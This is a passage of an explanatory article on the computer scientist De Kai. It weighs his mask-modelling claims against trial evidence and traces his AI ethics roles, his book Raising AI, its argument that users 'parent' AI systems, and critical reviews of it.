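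### Evidence from other models and trials

Other researchers' models did not support a general threshold of 80 per cent. In *To mask or not to mask*, Eikenberry, Mancuso and colleagues (2020) found that transmission fell almost in proportion to the product of mask effectiveness and the share of people wearing masks. Inverse's *Covid-19 second wave could be prevented if 50% of people do this* described two models in which routine mask use by half the population was enough to stop an outbreak from growing.

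These results can be consistent with De Kai's. An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so a steady fall in transmission can eventually make a growing epidemic shrink. The share of people who need to wear masks to reach that point depends on how contagious the virus is, how well the masks work and what other measures are in place. De Kai and colleagues listed similar conditions in their conclusion, but in interviews De Kai often gave 80 to 90 per cent as if it were a fixed requirement.

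Trials are a better test than simulations of whether masks work in practice. De Kai and colleagues wrote in the white paper that masks "indisputably" protect individuals, but the trial evidence at the time was less certain. *Face Mask Use in the Community for Reducing the Spread of COVID-19*, a review of research up to 22 April 2020, covers three randomised trials with 4,017 participants. Infections were somewhat less common among people assigned to wear masks, but the difference could have been due to chance.

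*Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest later test, a trial with 342,183 adults in 600 villages in Bangladesh. The researchers gave out free masks and promoted their use in half the villages, where mask wearing rose to 42.3 per cent, compared with 13.3 per cent in the others. The share of people who had symptoms and tested positive for antibodies was about 9 per cent lower in the villages given masks, with a margin of error from an 18 per cent reduction to almost none.

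Surgical masks reduced these infections by about 11 per cent overall and 35 per cent among people aged 60 or over. The result was inconclusive for cloth masks, which De Kai and his co-authors had recommended for the public, maintaining that the benefits would hold even with homemade ones.

Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022), in *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial*, questioned whether masks caused the reduction. Case counts were almost the same, at 1,086 in the villages that received masks and 1,106 in the others. The rates differed mainly because staff had enrolled about 9 per cent more people in the mask villages. Staff knew which villages were receiving masks when they enrolled people, which may have affected who took part.

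The trial is therefore weak evidence of a modest benefit when about 40 per cent of people wear masks. It did not test De Kai's main proposal, because mask wearing never came near 80 per cent. Abaluck and colleagues extrapolated that near-universal masking might have an effect several times larger.

The best-known review of the trials is Cochrane's *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (2023). It covers evidence published up to October 2022, and its findings on masks were inconclusive. Some commentators took this as proof that masks do not work, but Karla Soares-Weiser, editor-in-chief of Cochrane, a medical research network, called that inaccurate and misleading. The review examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, and many people in the trials did not wear them consistently.

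*Reconciling the efficacy and effectiveness of masking on epidemic outcomes* reports that masks reduced inhaled particles by about 50 to more than 90 per cent in laboratory tests, while the trials that found a benefit measured one of only 10 to 25 per cent. De Kai's assumption of 70 per cent is reasonable for a mask in a laboratory. But people wear masks loosely, take them off to eat and catch the virus at home, so his model better estimates what consistent mask wearing could achieve than what a mask policy would achieve.

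## From AI ethics roles to Raising AI

In March 2019 Google appointed De Kai to an advisory council on AI ethics, which it closed nine days later. Over the next six years he developed the argument he makes in *Raising AI*, that AI systems learn their behaviour from ordinary people, who should therefore act as their parents.

### Google's advisory council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019. The company had published AI principles the year before, after a backlash over its work on a US military drone programme. Walker wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council would discuss difficult cases under those principles, such as facial recognition. It had eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a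 conservative think tank. Google planned four meetings that year, starting in April, and a public report on the discussions.

Google employees immediately protested James's appointment. In *Raising AI* (2025), De Kai recalled that thousands objected to her after she tweeted against transgender people's access to their preferred restrooms. Google ended the council on 4 April, before it began work. De Kai's biographies accurately call him an inaugural member, but the title means only that Google chose him.

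De Kai, an unpaid member of ATEAC, complains that the press wrongly described it as an independent oversight board. Google's announcement supports him, because it presented the council as a source of outside views to complement the company's internal governance. He is less convincing about why the council failed. He blames AI-driven social media for amplifying fear on all sides, but he gives no evidence that algorithms affected the outcome. The employees objected to a specific appointment by their own employer, which they would have heard about without social media.

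On 1 April, three days before the council closed, De Kai gave the South China Morning Post an interview titled *People need to wake up to dangers of AI*. He warned that people would soon be able to produce fleets of armed drones. He also rejected the popular description of AI as a "fourth industrial revolution", because earlier revolutions had automated muscle power while AI was replacing human thought and opinion. He thought trying to control AI the way governments control uranium was wishful thinking, and concluded that "our priority is to alter human culture". He later took a similar position in *Raising AI*.

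### Teaching, talks and The Future Society

De Kai's AI ethics course at HKUST covered the "exploitation of unconscious biases", according to HKUST's *COMP4901M Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). The March 2020 talk in which he supported mask wearing was on the same subject. A recommendation system can exploit a bias without anyone intending it to. If people tend to click on stories that confirm their beliefs, a system trained to get clicks will learn to show them more of those stories. In June, on The Technically Human Podcast's *Making up our minds* (2020), he discussed whether AI with human biases would drive extremism.

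He is also on the board of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit in the US and Europe. It began in 2014 as an incubator at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to InfluenceWatch's *The Future Society*. The nonprofit has advised EU policymakers since 2018, helped Rwanda, Ghana and Tunisia with AI policy, and co-founded the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI governance.

The society's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Future Society Inc*, list De Kai as an unpaid director every year from 2019 to 2024. ProPublica shows no directors' names for earlier years, so he could have joined before 2019. But the biography Google (2019) published with the ATEAC announcement does not mention the society, which suggests he joined later that year. He apparently still serves, since his speakers' agency lists him as a board member in a profile that also promotes *Raising AI*.

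While the EU was still preparing its AI Act, De Kai told The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that the society was "literally helping draft passages" of it. InfluenceWatch confirms that the society made proposals on EU AI law, but does not identify any wording the society contributed or any part De Kai played.

In the same interview, De Kai said companies deploying AI should list its possible unintended consequences and publish the list alongside their privacy policies. He also thought they should be liable for negligence if they failed to look for such dangers.

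De Kai had recently given a TEDx talk called "The biggest fear with AI is fear itself". He argued that people should worry less about robot overlords than about AI making them more afraid of one another while also giving them access to weapons of mass destruction, because one frightened person might then be enough to cause a catastrophe. The organisers introduced him as the author of a forthcoming book called *Artificial Children*. He later changed the title to *Raising AI*, and MIT Press published it on 3 June 2025. By his own account, he had been writing it for ten years.

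### The argument of the book

De Kai starts from the observation that AI systems learn from what people do online. He mainly means the systems that choose what to show people on services like YouTube, Instagram and Amazon, but he includes chatbots, which learn from text that people have written. When someone clicks on an angry video and ignores a calm one, the recommendation system gets an example of what to show next.

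De Kai concludes that people are role models for AI whether they want to be or not, which he sums up as "we are the training data". On the podcast *Team Human*, he argued that, as with children, how people behave in front of an AI system matters more than what they tell it.

He does not think regulation or technical safeguards change this. He told an audience at Georgetown University that he would continue to work on both, but that people would still be the "parental role models". Even a well-regulated recommendation system has to use each person's behaviour to estimate what they want.

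De Kai therefore advises users to change what they click, share and say. He suggests that they read more stories about other cultures and from contrasting perspectives, and like or share reasoned discussions instead of insults. He chose the image of parenthood partly to motivate them. In a passage quoted by the South China Morning Post, he writes that most adults say having children is what makes them most want to become better people.

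He also hopes AI can help people understand one another. He distinguishes between sympathy, a reaction to someone's feelings from one's own point of view, and what he calls conscious cognitive empathy, the deliberate effort to see things as a person from another group does. This takes mental work, and he thinks AI could make it easier, much as a phone's contact list saves people from memorising numbers. He calls this "cultural translation" and presents it as the next step in his research after language translation. In the preface he describes it as a goal, without presenting a working system or results.

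De Kai also draws a political conclusion from the argument. He told the *South China Morning Post* that he disliked the usual picture of AI as a race between the US and China, and preferred to call it "the AI climate change challenge". He meant that AI changes the social climate in which everyone competes. A country could lead in AI and still suffer from polarisation that AI has made worse.

The comparison suits recommendation systems better than weapons. AI drones, which De Kai considers one of the main dangers, can give a country a military advantage, so the rivalry is real. He acknowledged this when he told The Innovator that governments needed to "de-escalate the AI arms race dynamics". He said HKUST and Tsinghua University in Beijing were organising a summit for this purpose, with participants from Europe and the US.

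### Algorithmic censorship and neginformation

De Kai is especially concerned about what people do not see. A feed or search engine picks perhaps 100 items for someone and leaves out billions. He calls this algorithmic censorship in *Raising AI*. His example is a search for "climate change is a hoax perpetrated by the Chinese". The system could return 100 items that seem to prove the claim and none that contradict it, and the user would have no way of knowing what was missing.

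He says he means no moral judgement by "censorship", because nobody could sort through the whole internet without help. But this makes the term so broad that it would also cover a newspaper editor choosing stories, and it blurs the difference between a page a search engine ranks low and one a government bans. His underlying point holds without the word, since people cannot correct for omissions they do not notice.

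Neginformation is De Kai's term for facts that mislead because of what they leave out. For example, a chatbot might summarise a drug trial by reporting the benefits but omitting the side effects. Every sentence would be true, but a patient could still make a bad decision. De Kai thinks this danger is greater with chatbots than with older search engines because their fluent answers give no hint that anything is missing. He is not entirely consistent about the term and sometimes uses it for the missing context itself.

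De Kai asks people how much of what they see should confirm what they already believe. He reports that nearly everyone wants some balance, but their answers vary widely when he presses them for a proportion. Many change their answer when the search is for Holocaust denial or a flat Earth.

De Kai concludes that a fixed proportion is the wrong approach. He wants the systems to select material by standards such as verifiability, logical consistency, expert consensus and whether it includes the crucial context. He also wants companies to disclose their criteria, even though they often treat their algorithms as trade secrets.

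These proposals fit poorly with his advice to users. A recommendation system that learns from clicks learns what is popular, and De Kai himself calls deciding by popularity "intellectual bullying". To make a system favour verifiable claims, its developers would have to change what they train it to do. Users could demand that change but could not make it by clicking.

### How much users can change

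A user's clicks clearly affect that user's own feed. Someone who regularly opens articles from several political viewpoints will probably see more such articles. The effect on everyone else is much smaller. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, therefore describes De Kai's advice as "harm reduction" rather than parenthood. The advice helps people cope with a system they did not design and cannot alter.

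If millions of people followed the advice, the combined effect could be large. But most of the benefit would go to others, so each person would have little reason to make the effort.

The book's strongest case of outside influence is that of Caolan Robertson, a young British video maker. InfoWars and similar organisations hired him to produce videos that would draw people towards extremism. He learned that YouTube's system favoured controversial videos over more balanced ones, and made his own accordingly. His case shows that people outside a company can manipulate its system, at least if they study it and make videos for a living.

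It also shows that the company's own choices matter. De Kai explains that developers train these systems to hold people's attention because attention brings in advertising and sales. Robertson exploited that objective. As long as YouTube kept it, a system that learned from better-behaved users would still be trained to keep them watching.

With chatbots, an individual has even less influence. Someone who posts 1,000 words a day for 20 years writes 7.3 million words. Even if a developer used all of them as training data, they would make up less than one word in a million of a ten-trillion-word dataset, a realistic size for a large model. That share could matter more on an obscure subject that few others write about.

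Developers also decide which text to use. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. This supports De Kai's view that what people share can shape an AI system. But the links shaped GPT-2 only because OpenAI chose that rule, and the Reddit users did not know they were selecting training data.

After this first stage, developers train a chatbot again on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. Some also write down principles and use another AI model to rate the answers against them. This is why a chatbot can politely decline to insult someone despite having learned from many insults. The second stage does not erase everything learned in the first, so common prejudices in the original text can still affect the answers. The public's behaviour therefore affects chatbots, but mostly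 in aggregate and after developers have filtered and corrected for it.

De Kai partly answers this by comparing technology companies to schools and saying that parents cannot leave everything to the school. He wants the public to act like a parent-teacher association, debating what AI should show people and pressing companies and regulators to carry out the result. This is a more plausible way for users to influence AI than clicking, because it targets the people who set the objectives.

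But he did little to organise it. In the book he directed readers to a web page where they could get involved. Ten months after publication, the LessWrong reviewer found that the page led to a subscription form for De Kai's newsletter, with no mention of parent-teacher associations.

### The child analogy

The LessWrong reviewer agrees with De Kai that it is better to think about raising AI than about defending against it, but thinks he misidentifies the parents. Children copy classmates and neighbours too, but that does not make those people their parents. A parent takes responsibility for a child and controls its early environment. By this standard, the engineers who train a model are its parents, and users are more like the community it grows up in.

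This objection is largely right about responsibility. Unlike users, engineers can retrain a model, change its objective or withdraw it. But the reviewer is too harsh in saying that De Kai asks the least of the people closest to the problem. He calls for companies to disclose how their algorithms select information, and he had already told The Innovator that they should be liable for negligence.

The analogy also breaks down over motives. De Kai describes recommendation systems as attention-seeking children, but acknowledges that human attention-seeking comes from emotions such as loneliness and jealousy, while the systems' attention-seeking comes from a commercial objective. A parent can comfort a lonely child, but nothing comparable would work on a system that developers have trained to maximise viewing time.

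De Kai adds urgency by claiming that "we are the last generation of humans that gets to parent AIs". He told the Georgetown audience that AI systems in laboratories will do most of the parenting after this generation. The prediction has some basis, since developers already use AI models to write training examples and judge other models' answers. However, people still choose the judging models and the standards they apply, so human influence may continue but be held by fewer people.

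The claim also fits his argument about chatbots better than his argument about recommendation systems. Chatbots can learn increasingly from other AI systems, but an ordinary user already has little influence on them. Recommendation systems respond to users much more directly, and they must keep learning from people as long as they try to predict what people will click, so they have no obvious last generation of parents.

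### Reviews

The trade reviews were favourable. Kirkus Reviews calls *Raising AI* "clear and engaging" and praises its humour and examples. It also notes that De Kai does not focus on jobs or dwell on the economics of AI companies. The limited attention to economics is a significant gap, because he traces the behaviour he wants to correct to the pursuit of advertising and sales revenue. Whether his proposals could work depends largely on whether companies would accept less of that revenue.

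Reviewing *Raising AI* for *Foreword Reviews*, Cacciatore finds a strong argument for treating AI as a childlike entity that deserves moral and emotional investment. The magazine states that it only recommends books it loves, so a positive review there is weaker evidence of a book's quality than one from a publication that also prints negative reviews.

The LessWrong reviewer was far more critical and accused De Kai of spreading neginformation himself. De Kai writes that heads of technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, had "begged for regulation". The reviewer points out that Bezos had publicly opposed regulation, and that Zuckerberg had signed a letter calling for simpler European data rules, which would have made it easier for Meta to train AI on its users' data. The reviewer also objects that De Kai gives no source for a generalisation that neurodivergent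 people lack common sense and emotional intelligence. These are fair complaints about a book in which De Kai asks AI systems to favour verifiable claims and include crucial context. But the reviewer, too, repeats the unsupported claim that De Kai's web translator "spawned" Google Translate.

### The paperback, the award and the Empathetic AI Institute

MIT Press released the paperback in June 2026. Agenda Bookshop's *Raising AI* gives the date as 2 June, and De Kai announced the release in his newsletter that month, according to Reletter's *Raising AI by De Kai*. In the same post, he connected the book to a debate about Pope Leo's encyclical on AI. De Kai's biography on the website of Videotage, a Hong Kong media arts organisation, gives March 2026, which was probably an earlier planned date.

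That biography and Speakers Connect's both call the book "award winning" without naming an award. The bookseller Porchlight, which published De Kai's *An Excerpt from Raising AI*, longlisted the book in the innovation and creativity category of its 2025 business book awards. A longlisting is not an award, so the description is unsupported unless the book has won a prize elsewhere.

Both biographies also state that De Kai "recently founded" the Empathetic AI Institute. The Videotage version refers to the March paperback as forthcoming, so he had probably founded the institute by early 2026. The name suggests a link to his proposal that AI should help people develop empathy, but neither biography describes the institute's staff, funding or work. His speakers' agency omits it from its headline list of his positions, and so far the only evidence that it exists is his own publicity.

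Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, published a book in 2026 that is also called *Raising AI*. De Kai was not involved in it.
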